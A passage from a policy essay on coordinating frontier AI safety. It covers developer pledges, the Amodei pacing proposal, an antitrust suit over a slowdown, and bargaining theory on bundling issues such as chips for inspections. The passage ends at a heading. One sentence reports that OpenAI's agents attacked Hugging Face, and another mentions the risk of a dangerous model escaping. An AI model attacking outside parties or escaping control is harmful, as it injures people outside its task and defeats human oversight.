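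Anthropic (2026) gives three reasons for the change: a political climate hostile to regulation, safeguards at the highest levels that one company can hardly build alone, and a "zone of ambiguity" in measuring what models can do. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests do not show that the risk is high. Longer laboratory studies take so much time that stronger models are released before the studies end. A rule triggered by a capability could face the same problem, since the parties may never agree that a model has reached it.

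Anthropic also adopted commitments that apply where it can be confident that other relevant developers are following the same recommendations. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July, still lists an appendix on them. Anthropic itself judges whether the condition is met, so no outsider can establish that it has been and hold the company to it. Every other developer can also give the same reason for waiting.

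### The September exchange

Seven months later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for the missing coordination. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, sets out the three proposals in his essay of 12 September, "We Must Pace the Frontier". First, outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on checkpoints, at which a model with a given dangerous ability must pass given safety tests before further development. They might also agree to limit training compute and the use of AI in building AI. Third, other governments would later join under international inspection.

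Anthropic committed itself only to the evaluators, and did so unilaterally. It promised them desks, badges, laptops and "permissions mostly comparable to what internal risk assessment teams have", according to International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, matched that commitment the same day, Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, endorsed the essay in three words.

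Two rivals had accepted evaluators within hours, although no law required it and neither had a guarantee that the other would follow through. A statute requiring evaluators would therefore be a small burden for those two, and a government should not concede much to get it. Neither company bound itself to a cap on computing or a common release schedule, the measures that would most disadvantage a company acting alone. Altman's pledge also fell short of a conditional commitment, because he named no event that would trigger it or release him from it.

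A company that promises to give evaluators access gives up less if it chooses and pays the evaluator than if it must admit whomever a regulator sends. The American Conservative's essay claims that Anthropic has since hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not endorse the slowdown. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*, a French report on the legal debate, he argued that developers already have a strong incentive to fix their models because consumers will never buy a dangerous product. This argument is reasonable for harm to customers but much weaker for harm to companies that aren't customers, such as Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents attacked in July.

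### What competition law allows

Antitrust law may prevent developers from agreeing on a common rule even if they all want one. The US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as fixing prices or restricting output, as illegal whatever their motive. They judge others by a "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Holland & Knight warn that a court could see a joint slowdown as a restriction of output. They think a court would take a very different view of a promise to fund safety research together, with each company still setting its own timetable.

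Safety is a poor defence if a court sees an agreement as a bare restriction on competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the engineers' association had banned competitive bidding and argued that low bids would lead to unsafe structures. The Supreme Court refused to accept that competition itself was dangerous. An antitrust expert surveyed for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) cited the case as a reason agencies arguably may not weigh gains in safety against lost competition.

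On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, in a federal court in California, seeking triple damages and an injunction. They allege that the companies made an agreement to slow AI development that was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the complaint relies on public statements and press reports, not internal documents. Amodei had written that some coordination would need government mediation or an antitrust waiver. Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for one, and the next day its policy chief confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs treat the request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew the legal risk. They do not allege that the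 safety concerns are fake.

The case was still at an early stage in late October, when the plaintiffs were urging the judge not to let SpaceXAI separate itself from the case and opposing its attempt to invoke arbitration (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). But the suit has already changed what a developer can safely say. To make a conditional pledge, a developer has to announce "I will if you will", and the plaintiffs offer that kind of announcement as evidence of a conspiracy.

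Developers have little official guidance on working together. The Biden administration withdrew the guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened an inquiry into new ones in February 2026 but had issued none by the summer, according to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*. By October, AI companies had asked both Congress and the regulators for a broad antitrust exemption to cover a coordinated slowdown (Koenig 2026, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, as saying that "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". It also reports that the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust work offered to meet any laboratory with a concrete concern, and that the department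 was considering new guidance.

The most likely template for guidance is a 2014 policy statement in which the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that competitors could generally share technical information about cyber threats, such as the signatures of an attack. Reports of AI incidents and model vulnerabilities resemble that information, but release dates, training budgets and the pace of research do not, because companies compete on them. Private plaintiffs could still sue, since guidance describes only what the agencies will prosecute, although judges might find it persuasive.

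Most of the Chamber's experts opposed an exemption and thought guidance would help. Some lawyers believe the companies already have more room than they claim. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements preventing a catastrophe ultimately increase output and are lawful, according to Clubic. But Roger Alford, a former senior official in the same division, sees a risk if companies agree not to deploy safety measures. The European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion because, after working together on emissions technology, they agreed not to do better than the law required. Developers who write a common standard should therefore make it a minimum that each is free to exceed.

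The easiest way for developers to avoid a conspiracy suit may be a law that requires the conduct. A company that tests because a statute requires it has not agreed with its rivals to test. The plaintiffs stress that no agency compelled the slowdown, which suggests that a legal order would weaken their case. Amodei prefers regulation for another reason, that it "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". So a government can offer developers two things they cannot give each other: the participation of reluctant rivals and protection from a conspiracy suit. Both widen the range of possible deals and require little of the government, though an American law would not settle a developer's position under European competition law.

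### Outsiders and the missing enforcer

Even a legal private agreement would need someone to notice and punish breaches. Companies could write a contract with damages, but a court would not enforce it if it found the contract to be an illegal restraint of trade. Each company could instead threaten, as states do, to abandon its own limits if another cheats. But the information it would need to detect cheating overlaps with the competitive secrets that antitrust law discourages rivals from sharing. Embedded evaluators might help if they reported only breaches.

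Developers that stay outside an agreement are a harder problem. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House meeting on 29 September where six companies signed the accord, but did not sign it themselves. Developers abroad would also be outside any American agreement. Meta's position shows why a low number of signatures can overstate or understate what developers would accept. Zuckerberg signed the accord, which asks for audits, a fortnight after declining to back a slowdown, so he seems to object to limits on pace.

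### Five instruments between a pledge and a law

The September accord is one of a series of texts that began with company promises and, in some places, moved into law. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 developers from several countries, including Zhipu of China, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep severe risks below thresholds it would set itself.

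The EU turned a similar idea into a code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act's duties apply to companies whether or not they sign, and those that don't must show by other means that they comply. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to write, publish and follow their own safety frameworks. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act that December, after negotiating amendments that brought it closer to California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

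| Instrument | Whom it covers | Main demand | If a company breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 20 developers that chose to sign | Publish a framework; stop if risks exceed one's own thresholds | No legal penalty |
| White House Accord, 2026 | Six US companies that chose to sign | Internal controls, an internal checking team, an outside auditor, a board committee | No legal penalty |
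| EU code of practice, 2025 | Signatories; the AI Act's duties also bind others | A safety framework; proceed only if systemic risks are acceptable | Fines under the Act of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models, with most duties for those earning over $500 million a year | Publish and follow a framework; report critical incidents, normally within 15 days | Up to $1 million for each violation |
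| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Publish a framework; report incidents within 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |

The accord is least demanding on auditing and testing, because it names no common auditor and no testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. Its signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and those meetings will raise the antitrust question again if the signatories move from discussing controls to discussing timing.

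California's SB 53 is unusual because the company writes the obligation that the state enforces. Developers can accept the law easily because they can promise what they already do. But breaking an enforceable promise can have legal consequences, so the law also gives companies a reason to promise less. Anthropic's scaling policy became more modest in version 3.0, which took effect less than two months after SB 53 did. The timing does not show that the law caused the change, and Anthropic gives other reasons for it. Anthropic also complies with laws like SB 53 through a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, so breaking a promise in the scaling policy may have no legal consequence unless that document repeats the promise.

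### Whether pledges delay the law

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) offers an economic theory of why companies would regulate themselves before a law requires it. In its model, consumers can win a law only by paying the cost of organising politically. Companies move first and can clean up voluntarily just enough that a law is no longer worth that cost to consumers.

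The same logic applies to the testing rule that is worth 10 to a government and costs a developer 6. Suppose that passing a law takes time and political effort that the government values at 5. It gains a net 5 by legislating, so it will. But if the developer first pledges the cheapest measures, which cost it 2 and are worth 5 to the government, a law would add only another 5. The effort of passing it would cancel that out, so the government has no reason to legislate. The developer saves 4 and the government is no worse off, which is why Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett found that self-regulation can benefit both sides even when it prevents a law.

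One test of part of the theory used data on toxic chemical releases in American states, with membership of conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation. Companies reduced releases more where the threat was greater. This supports the claim that the threat leads companies to make voluntary efforts, but it is weaker evidence that those efforts then kept laws from passing.

The result also assumes that companies do what they pledge. If the developer delivers only half of what it pledged, the government gets 2.5 when it could have had 5 from a law. The government would legislate if it knew, so whether a pledge harmlessly replaces a law or deprives the public of one depends on whether anyone checks compliance.

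The available checks are not encouraging. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that 12 of the 20 signatories had published safety frameworks by March 2025, a month after the Seoul deadline, and xAI's was only a draft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on promises they had made to the Biden administration from 2023. On average, they earned just over half of the available points, and OpenAI did best with 83 per cent. On protecting model weights, the average was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero. The scores rest on public disclosures, so a company that guards its weights well but says nothing would also get zero. A government that relies on pledges has the same problem, since it cannot give companies credit for protection they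 don't disclose.

An older case suggests that joining a scheme can be a poor sign of effort. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, studied Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme. They found no evidence that it had sped up its members' environmental improvement, and some evidence that members improved more slowly than other companies. They blamed the lack of penalties for companies that joined and did little.

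Defenders of pledges reply that they give legislators something to write into law. Anthropic claims that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks broadly similar to its own within months of the first one in 2023, and that the principles behind these documents helped to inform SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU code. Anthropic has an interest in that account, but all three do require developers to publish the kind of framework the companies had invented.

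Both sides have a point, because pledges seem to have shaped laws that legislators already intended to pass. EU governments gave final approval to the AI Act on 21 May 2024, the same day that companies announced the Seoul commitments, so Europe had decided to regulate before companies made those promises. The companies' frameworks then supplied much of the detail. Washington had made no such decision, and in February 2026, two and a half years after its first policy, Anthropic conceded that talk of safety had yet to gain meaningful traction there.

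The most demanding promise has also been the least fully written into law. The Seoul signatories promised to stop if they could not control a model's risks. The EU code keeps a version of that duty, but SB 53 has no general ban on releasing a dangerous model. In 2024 California's legislature passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm and to be able to shut a model down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it months after signing in Seoul, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. OpenAI argued that the federal government should set such rules, so its opposition does not prove that its pledge was insincere, but it does show that a company may value being able to withdraw a promise.

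The White House Accord gives negotiators an easy way to find out what developers can accept. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the signatories as saying that, as the technology develops, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Congress could put the four layers of control into a bill almost word for word, add a fine, and ask each of the six companies for its position. Amodei has been asking for binding audits since June, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, so Anthropic would find it hard to oppose the bill. A company that disputes only the size of the fine is willing to be bound by the duties. If a company supports the accord but opposes the same text as law, it probably wants to keep the option of breaking it.

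## Deciding which issues to bundle

Once a negotiator knows roughly what each side can accept, some issues will turn out to have no terms acceptable to both. One side would lose by agreeing, and the other usually cannot compensate it with money because legislatures rarely let governments pay for treaty obligations. A government can still offer a concession on another issue.

### How a link creates a deal

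Suppose the United States wants inspectors in Chinese data centres and China wants licences to buy advanced American chips. In a common unit, the United States would gain 10 from inspections and China would lose 6, while China would gain 8 from the licences and the United States would lose 3. Each government would refuse the other's request if it were negotiated separately, but if they settle both together, the United States gains 7 and China gains 2. The economists Robert Tollison and Thomas Willett made the classic statement of this argument in 1979. As Vaaßen summarises it, linking issues can benefit everyone by removing obstacles to dividing the gains. Linking is a substitute for money, because governments that could pay each other freely would settle each issue separately and gain the same total of 9.

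Linking issues can help even when each would produce a deal alone. For example, two equally strong sides might be dividing two pies of equal size, where one side values the first pie twice as much as the second and the other has the opposite preference. If they split each pie in half, each side gets 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. If they bargain over both at once, each takes the whole of its favourite and gets 2. The gain comes entirely from their different priorities, so linking would add nothing if both sides valued the pies equally.

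The gain from bundling may also go to only one side. Suppose the first pie is three times as large as the second. Splitting each pie in half now gives 3.5 to the side that prefers the large pie and 2.5 to the other. If they bargain over both pies together, Nash's rule of maximising the product of the gains gives them 5 and 2.5. The second side gets all of the small pie and a sixth of the large one, which is worth the same 2.5 as its two halves. So a party that cares most about the minor item on the agenda has little reason to want a package unless the others offer it something more.

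A party can even lose from linking issues. Suppose the United States and China could settle chip sales on terms that give China 6*y* and the United States 4(1 − *y*), where *y* runs from 0 to 1. Negotiated alone, this issue settles at *y* = 0.5, with China gaining 3 and the United States 2. Washington then ties the sales to inspections of strength *x*, also between 0 and 1, which cost China 2 + 4*x* and are worth 12*x* to the United States. Under Nash's rule, China gets the best possible chip terms (*y* = 1) in return for inspections at half strength (*x* = 0.5), so the United States gains 6 and China gains 2. The total gain rises from 5 to 8, but China's share falls from 3 to 2. China would still sign, because it gains nothing without a deal, but it would have done better to keep inspections off the agenda. A government that refuses to discuss an issue may therefore be protecting a good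 deal elsewhere.

### Bundles as a way round private information

In all these examples, each side knows the other's values. When they have to guess, worthwhile deals can fail. Jackson, Sonnenschein and Xing (2016), in *A Theory of Efficient Negotiations*, give the example of a rug that is worth 0 or 8 to Alice, who owns it, and 2 or 10 to Bob, with each value equally likely. When trading would gain them 10 in total, a well-designed procedure always leads to a trade. When it would gain them only 2, even the best procedure fails to produce a trade one time in six.

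Now suppose Alice has four rugs and each of the four combinations of values occurs exactly once. Alice and Bob both know that trade could produce a total gain of 10 + 2 + 2 = 14, but neither knows which rugs should change hands. Two of the rugs are worth 0 to Alice. If they haggle over each rug separately, she would have to ask no more than 2 for each of these to be sure of selling both immediately. She does better by asking more, selling the one Bob likes, and coming back to the other later, but this wastes time. If she can price combinations, she can ask one price for those two rugs plus either of the others and let Bob choose, without having to find out which rugs he likes. The three rugs that should change hands are worth 8 to her and 22 to him, so a price of 15 splits the gain equally.

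In *Negotiations with Multidimensional Uncertainty and the Efficiency of Integrated Deals*, Jackson, Sonnenschein and colleagues (2025) proved the general result and tested it in the laboratory. They consider two parties who know the total surplus but not which combination of issues would produce it. Bochet, Khanna and Siegenthaler (2023), in *Beyond Dividing the Pie*, state the theorem in two parts. If the parties can make offers on bundles, then in every equilibrium they agree immediately, realise the whole surplus, and divide it as they would if neither had any secrets. If they can only make offers on single issues, every equilibrium wastes some of the surplus. In an equilibrium, each side makes its best choices given its beliefs and updates those beliefs correctly as offers arrive.

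Bochet and colleagues work through an example with three items, A, B and C. The buyer values each at 0.5. The seller's costs are 0.4, 0.9 and 0.4, so trading A and C but not B gives the largest total surplus, 0.2. The buyer knows only that each cost lies between 0 and 1, and can make one set of take-it-or-leave-it offers.

| What the buyer can do | What it offers | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Price single items, without knowing the total surplus | 0.25 for each | The seller refuses everything |
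| Price bundles too, without knowing the total | 0.25 for one, about 0.67 for two, about 1.12 for three | The seller refuses, because A and C cost it 0.8 |
| Price single items, knowing the total | At least 0.3 but less than 0.5 for each | The seller refuses anything below 0.4 |
| Price bundles, knowing the total | 0.3 for one, 0.8 for two, 1.3 for three | The seller sells A and C for 0.8 |

In the first row, the chance that a price *p* covers the seller's cost is *p*, so the buyer maximises *p*(0.5 − *p*) and offers 0.25. In the third row, a price of 0.5 would always secure the efficient trades but leave the buyer with nothing, so the buyer offers less and risks losing the deal. In the last row, the buyer prices each bundle at 0.2 less than the bundle is worth to it, so it gains 0.2 whichever one the seller picks. The seller would lose money on every bundle except A and C. The buyer takes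 the whole surplus only because the seller cannot make a counter-offer. If the two took turns making offers, they would divide the surplus as in Rubinstein's model.

A negotiator can use the idea without doing the arithmetic. Washington could write three complete packages it considers equally good, for example one with more chips and stricter inspections and another with fewer chips and only an incident channel, and let Beijing choose among them. Beijing's choice would be a more reliable guide to its priorities than its answer to a direct question, because misrepresenting its preferences would leave it with a package it likes less.

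### What people did with bundles

Bochet and colleagues tested the theorem with 510 participants in their main experiment at the University of Valencia. In each of ten rounds, a buyer and a seller bargained over three items by computer, without talking. The computer drew values and costs at random from 0 to 33, so about half of the items were worth trading. After the first minute, the negotiation had a 4 per cent chance of collapsing every ten seconds. Some pairs could make offers on bundles and others only on single items. Some participants knew only their own values or costs, some also knew the total surplus, and some knew both sides' values and costs.

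The researchers looked first at items with a surplus of 8 or less, which in theory private information should block from being traded. Among pairs who knew the total, those who could bundle traded 72 per cent of these items and those who could not traded 54 per cent. Pairs who knew nothing traded 57 per cent, so knowing the total did not help pairs who could not bundle. Pairs who knew everything traded 81 per cent. As the theorem implies, the advantage of bundling came entirely from rounds in which more than one item was worth trading.

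With larger surpluses, information made agreement less likely instead of more likely. For items with a surplus above 15, pairs who knew nothing reached agreement 91 per cent of the time, pairs who knew the total and could bundle 85 per cent, and pairs who knew everything 79 per cent. These figures compare informed with uninformed bargainers, so they are not evidence against bundling itself. Once people knew how much was at stake, some held out for more. The pairs most likely to fail included people who had chosen riskier lotteries in a separate task, or who had tried to keep more than half of the money in a simple sharing game.

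The two effects roughly cancelled out, and pairs in every version captured between 75 and 82 per cent of the available surplus, with no significant difference between versions. Bundling therefore mattered most for modest deals that would otherwise have failed. If the same holds for governments, a package probably won't improve a deal whose benefits are already obvious to everyone, and advertising the size of the gains may start a fight over who gets them.

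Participants also used bundles badly. Most began with offers on single items and turned to bundles later. This undermined the bundles because the theorem depends on both sides knowing how much surplus is left, and they no longer know this after one item has changed hands. Participants also asked for about 78 per cent of the total surplus in offers on all three items, compared with about 52 per cent in offers on one. It took repeated counter-offers to bring these demands down. When only one take-it-or-leave-it offer was allowed, bundling made no difference, although in theory one offer is enough.

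### What a buyer and a seller cannot show about a treaty

The participants in Valencia knew the total surplus because the experimenters told them. Nobody can tell governments what an AI agreement is worth, and their advisers disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. This matters because pairs who did not know the total did about equally well with and without bundles. Jackson and colleagues extend their theorem to cases where the parties know the total only approximately, but the result becomes fragile. In their 2016 draft, even slight uncertainty allows many equilibria in which one side draws extreme conclusions from an unexpected offer, and these disappear only if the model lets each side make occasional small mistakes. Pratt and Zeckhauser (1992) argue in *Multidimensional Bargains and the Desirability of Ex Post Inefficiency* that when parties hold relevant private information, bargains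 that get them to reveal it honestly must sacrifice some efficiency. Joint work on estimating risks before the main talks could therefore be worthwhile, since bundling needs a shared estimate of the total to be useful.

Trades in the laboratory are also final, while treaty obligations last for years and parties can break them. The participants in Valencia did not need a senate to approve their deals. Each item they traded had a fixed value, but in AI negotiations the value of one issue can depend on what is agreed on another. Chips are worth more to a state that faces no limit on training, and inspections are worth more to a state that has just sold chips. Bochet and colleagues list such interactions among the questions they leave open.

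A treaty usually has more than two parties, and any of them may be able to block the package or do better in a smaller group. *Negotiation across multiple issues* (Gayer and Persitz, 2016) studies settings where everyone must consent and the parties know the total payoffs but not how much comes from each issue. It assumes that a party agrees if it can imagine a breakdown of the payoffs in which every smaller group it belongs to does better on each issue by staying in. Under that assumption, linking issues can sustain cooperation that separate talks would not. This is encouraging, but the paper shows only which stable agreements exist, and a hundred delegations might not find one.

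### Deadlines and the size of a package

Theory gives negotiators little support for dropping a package deal when time is short. *Multi-Issue Negotiation with Deadlines* (Fatima, Wooldridge and Jennings, 2006) modelled two self-interested software agents dividing several issues before a deadline, with each issue losing value over time. It compared negotiating the issues as a package, separately but simultaneously, and one after another. The package was best for each side, and it was the only procedure that always produced a deal that could not be improved for one side without hurting the other. This held whether or not the agents knew each other's preferences, and whether or not the issues affected each other. The package could also finish as early as simultaneous talks, while sequential talks took longer. A companion paper, *On efficient procedures for multi-issue negotiation*, found that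 the package was still best for each side when neither knew the other's deadline.

Working out the best offer on a package can take more computation than on single issues, and people have much less capacity for this than software does. Herbst, Kemmerling and Neale (2017), in *All in, one-at-a-time or somewhere in the middle?*, ran simulated sales negotiations over six issues with 676 students and found that handling three issues at a time was the most effective strategy but the least efficient. They also found that mixed packages did better than packages with only one kind of issue. The mixed packages combined issues where one side's gain is the other's loss, such as price, with issues where the sides can trade because their priorities differ. A package on AI might therefore combine a contested limit on computing with an issue the sides value differently, such as incident reporting.

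Time for counter-offers seems to matter more than the absence of a deadline. In the experiments in *Package deals in multi-issue bilateral bargaining* (Rapoport, Seale and colleagues, 2023), a buyer and a seller priced several items as one package, which went through if neither lost money overall. Participants reached more deals when they could exchange offers before a deadline than when both sides simply submitted their prices. They often accepted a loss on one item to raise their total profit, as package deals require.

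### Alliances, farm trade and the Uruguay Round

Historians have better records of treaties than of failed talks, but a study of signed treaties alone cannot show whether linking issues makes agreement more likely. For *Does Issue Linkage Work?*, Poast (2012) collected data on failed alliance talks and compared them with successful ones. Between 1860 and 1945, European governments that offered trade concessions in alliance negotiations were substantially more likely to reach agreement. *Issue Linkage and International Cooperation*, the dissertation behind the article, puts the increase at 36 percentage points.

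That large effect is probably an upper estimate. Poast matched negotiations that were similar on the characteristics he could measure, but a government that adds trade to an alliance offer may want the alliance more. Trade offers had no positive effect on alliance talks between 1815 and 1859, so linkage does not always work.

The dissertation also examines whether linked promises last by looking at buffer states, which lie between two rivals that have recently fought a war. Other governments hesitate to promise these states protection and are tempted to abandon them. An ally that abandons an alliance with trade provisions also loses the trade. Buffer states with such alliances were invaded and occupied less often than those in other alliances, and their allies broke the terms less often.

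Farm trade shows how linking issues can change politics at home. Strong farm lobbies in Japan and Europe resisted imports for decades. In the Tokyo Round of trade talks in the 1970s, governments cut tariffs on manufactured goods but treated farming as a side issue. According to Schoppa, in *Agricultural Trade*, Europe then refused to change its farm policy and Japan kept its quotas on goods from rice to canned pineapple. Davis (2004), in *International Institutions and Issue Linkage*, analysed American negotiations with Japan and the European Union from 1970 to 1999 and found that both opened their farm markets further when an institution tied farming to industrial goods. Davis (2001), in *Linkage and Legalism in Institutions*, explains that higher stakes bring in new domestic lobbies. A Japanese carmaker, for example, has reason to lobby against rice quotas only once they threaten its access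 to foreign markets. The institution matters because it makes the link hard for governments to drop later.

Linking issues can also reduce support at home. Lee observes that American governments have long used linkage to broaden domestic coalitions for trade agreements, but some groups oppose the added issues.

The Uruguay Round, from 1986 to 1994, was the largest test of bundling. Governments treated the result as a "single undertaking", so no country could accept the parts it liked and refuse the rest. Rich countries wanted rules on services and intellectual property. Farm exporters wanted Europe and Japan to open their markets, and poorer countries wanted an end to quotas on clothing and textiles. The talks broke down over farming in Brussels in December 1990 and took another three years to finish. The final package replaced most farm quotas with tariffs, and even Japan agreed to admit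 a minimum amount of foreign rice. The package also added the new rules on services and intellectual property and created the World Trade Organization.

Some countries signed both because the package offered them a gain and because the large powers had made it harder to refuse. The United States and the European Community left the old trade agreement when they joined the new organisation, so a country that refused the package would have lost its guaranteed access to their markets. The benefits also arrived unevenly. Poorer countries had to meet most of the intellectual property rules by 2000, while rich importers kept most of the textile quotas that mattered until a ten-year transition ended in 2005. Governments applied the same all-or-nothing rule in the next round, Doha, which stalled.

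### Chips, model access and shared benefits in return for safeguards

In many proposals for international AI rules, states that lead in AI would supply something that others want, and those others would accept limits, inspections or security rules in exchange. Nuclear non-proliferation, the model the European Parliament chose, is a bundle of this kind. Under the 1968 treaty, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept inspections. In return the treaty protects their access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers promised to negotiate towards disarmament.

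Such bargains suit AI partly because an agreement on safety alone is hard to reach. Every state benefits if a dangerous model never escapes, including those that did nothing to prevent it. Suppose each of ten states could accept a limit that lowers its own payoff by 2 but reduces a shared risk by an amount worth 1 to every state. If all ten accept, each gains 10 − 2 = 8. But a state that stays out while the other nine accept gains 9, so each is tempted to leave. In *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations*, Carraro and Marchiori (2004) explain the standard remedy, which is to tie the shared good to a club good that members can deny to outsiders. If members also get access to computing worth 1.5, each gains 9.5 by staying and only 9 by leaving. Chips and model access are good candidates because a supplier can refuse to provide them. But exclusion works only if no rival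 supplier steps in. A club run by Washington alone would lose its leverage over states that could buy from China, and a Chinese club would have the same problem with American suppliers.

A benefit offered in exchange for signing can also help keep a state compliant if the supplier can withdraw it. In the earlier compliance example, with payoffs of 5 for cheating, 3 for complying and 1 without a deal, a state needed a discount factor of at least 0.5 to comply if the others caught cheating after one period. Suppose the other side also supplies rented computing worth 1 per period and stops when it finds a breach. The payoffs for cheating and complying rise to 6 and 4, the payoff without a deal stays at 1, and the required discount factor falls to 0.4. If the other side instead hands over chips that yield the same benefit for ever, all three payoffs rise by 1 and the requirement stays at 0.5.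 The chips may persuade the state to sign, but they give it no additional reason to comply afterwards.

| Payment | Can the supplier stop it after a breach? | Does it help the recipient train stronger models? |
|---|---|---|
| Chips shipped to the recipient | Only future deliveries | Yes |
| Rented computing in the supplier's data centres | Yes | Yes, though the supplier can restrict large training runs |
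| Use of a finished model on the supplier's servers | Yes | Less, though the recipient may train its own models on the answers |
| The model's weights | No | Yes |
| Funding, or tools for medicine and science | Yes, one instalment at a time | Mostly indirectly |

The last column matters most between the United States and China. Chips would help a follower catch up faster, so they are an awkward thing to offer in return for a promise of restraint. In the earlier example, the leader preferred a deal to a race only if parity was more than six or seven years away, and a generous chip licence could bring parity sooner than that. Washington's loss from the licences might then be far above the 3 in the first example. If it were 12, the United States would lose more from the package than it gained from the inspections. Access to finished models, or computing reserved for purposes other than training,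 gives China less of what it wants but does less to undermine the deal. Because American export controls now cover remote access to certain chips, Washington can also grant and withdraw rented computing by licence.

States that cannot train frontier models are easier to satisfy. A small country gives up almost nothing by promising not to build a system it could not afford, so it may accept data-centre security rules or incident reporting in return for modest benefits. It has more reason to worry that those benefits won't arrive, and the textile quotas suggest it should ask for delivery in the same year its own duties begin. Suppliers worry instead that a recipient will take the benefits and misuse them. India, which never joined the non-proliferation treaty, made the plutonium for its first nuclear test in 1974 in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

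Davis's findings suggest that such a bargain could win allies inside the United States. Nvidia wants to sell in China, and cloud companies want foreign customers. If a law allowed those sales only to countries that had accepted agreed safeguards, the companies would have a commercial reason to press both governments to adopt them. If the companies expect to get licences anyway, they will press for licences instead. The link between sales and safeguards therefore has to be harder to undo than a policy that one official can change. Trade institutions provided that kind of link for farming.

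September's Senate draft offers a similar bundle within the United States. It would give AI companies the single national rule they want in exchange for the duty of care and blocking power that supporters of regulation want, so both could gain. State legislatures would lose some of their authority, and they have no vote in Congress. Supporters of regulation would also risk a later Congress repealing the duty of care while keeping the ban on state laws. They could guard against this by writing into the law that the ban ends on the day the duty does.

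## Deciding which issues to split off

Bundling issues lets governments trade concessions on one for gains on another, but a single unsettled issue can then hold up all the others. Negotiators may therefore have to remove part of a package to reach any agreement.

### How a package blocks agreement

Suppose a package has five issues, each of which would take two years on average to settle alone. If the issues move independently, and each is as likely to close in one month as in the next, the last will close after 2 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5) years on average, or about 4.6. The other four have no effect until then. Some issues may never close. If negotiators have a 90 per cent chance of eventually settling each one, they have only a 59 per cent chance of settling all five. These estimates leave out the gains from bundling, since real issues are not independent and trades between them can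 improve the odds.

Adding an issue can also leave no terms that everyone would accept. In the earlier trade of chip licences for inspections, the United States gained 7 and China gained 2. Suppose Washington also demands inspections of nuclear command centres, to check that no machine can order a launch, and that this adds 3 to the US gain but takes 4 from China's. The package still produces a total gain of 8, but China now loses 2 and refuses. Dropping the new demand restores the deal. Sebenius (1983), in *Negotiation arithmetic*, treats the issues and parties as choices that negotiators make, and argues that changing either can create, shrink or destroy the range of possible deals.

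Adding an issue also adds people who can refuse the deal. A rule on testing commercial models concerns regulators and companies, but once it covers military systems, defence ministries have a say over the whole text. Fewer states may also join. Carraro and Marchiori point out that linking two agreements can increase membership in the one states are tempted to avoid and reduce it in the one they would have joined anyway. If sixty governments would share reports of AI incidents but only fifteen would also accept a limit on training, a package covering both would have fifteen members, and the other forty-five would share no reports.

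Some parties want the talks to fail. A government that opposes a popular rule takes the blame if it refuses outright, but it can get the same result by insisting that the rule wait for an issue on which agreement is unlikely. *Nothing is agreed until everything is agreed*, Jepsen's thesis on climate talks, describes the pessimists' view that packages encourage parties to withhold information, switch back and forth between issues and take the negotiations hostage. A party might hide how little it would lose by making a concession so that it can demand more in return later. It is hard to tell a hostage-taker from a party that only wants delay, but a hostage-taker would release the blocked issue in exchange for something. A negotiator can ask either of them to write down its terms.

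### Reykjavik and the missile treaty of 1987

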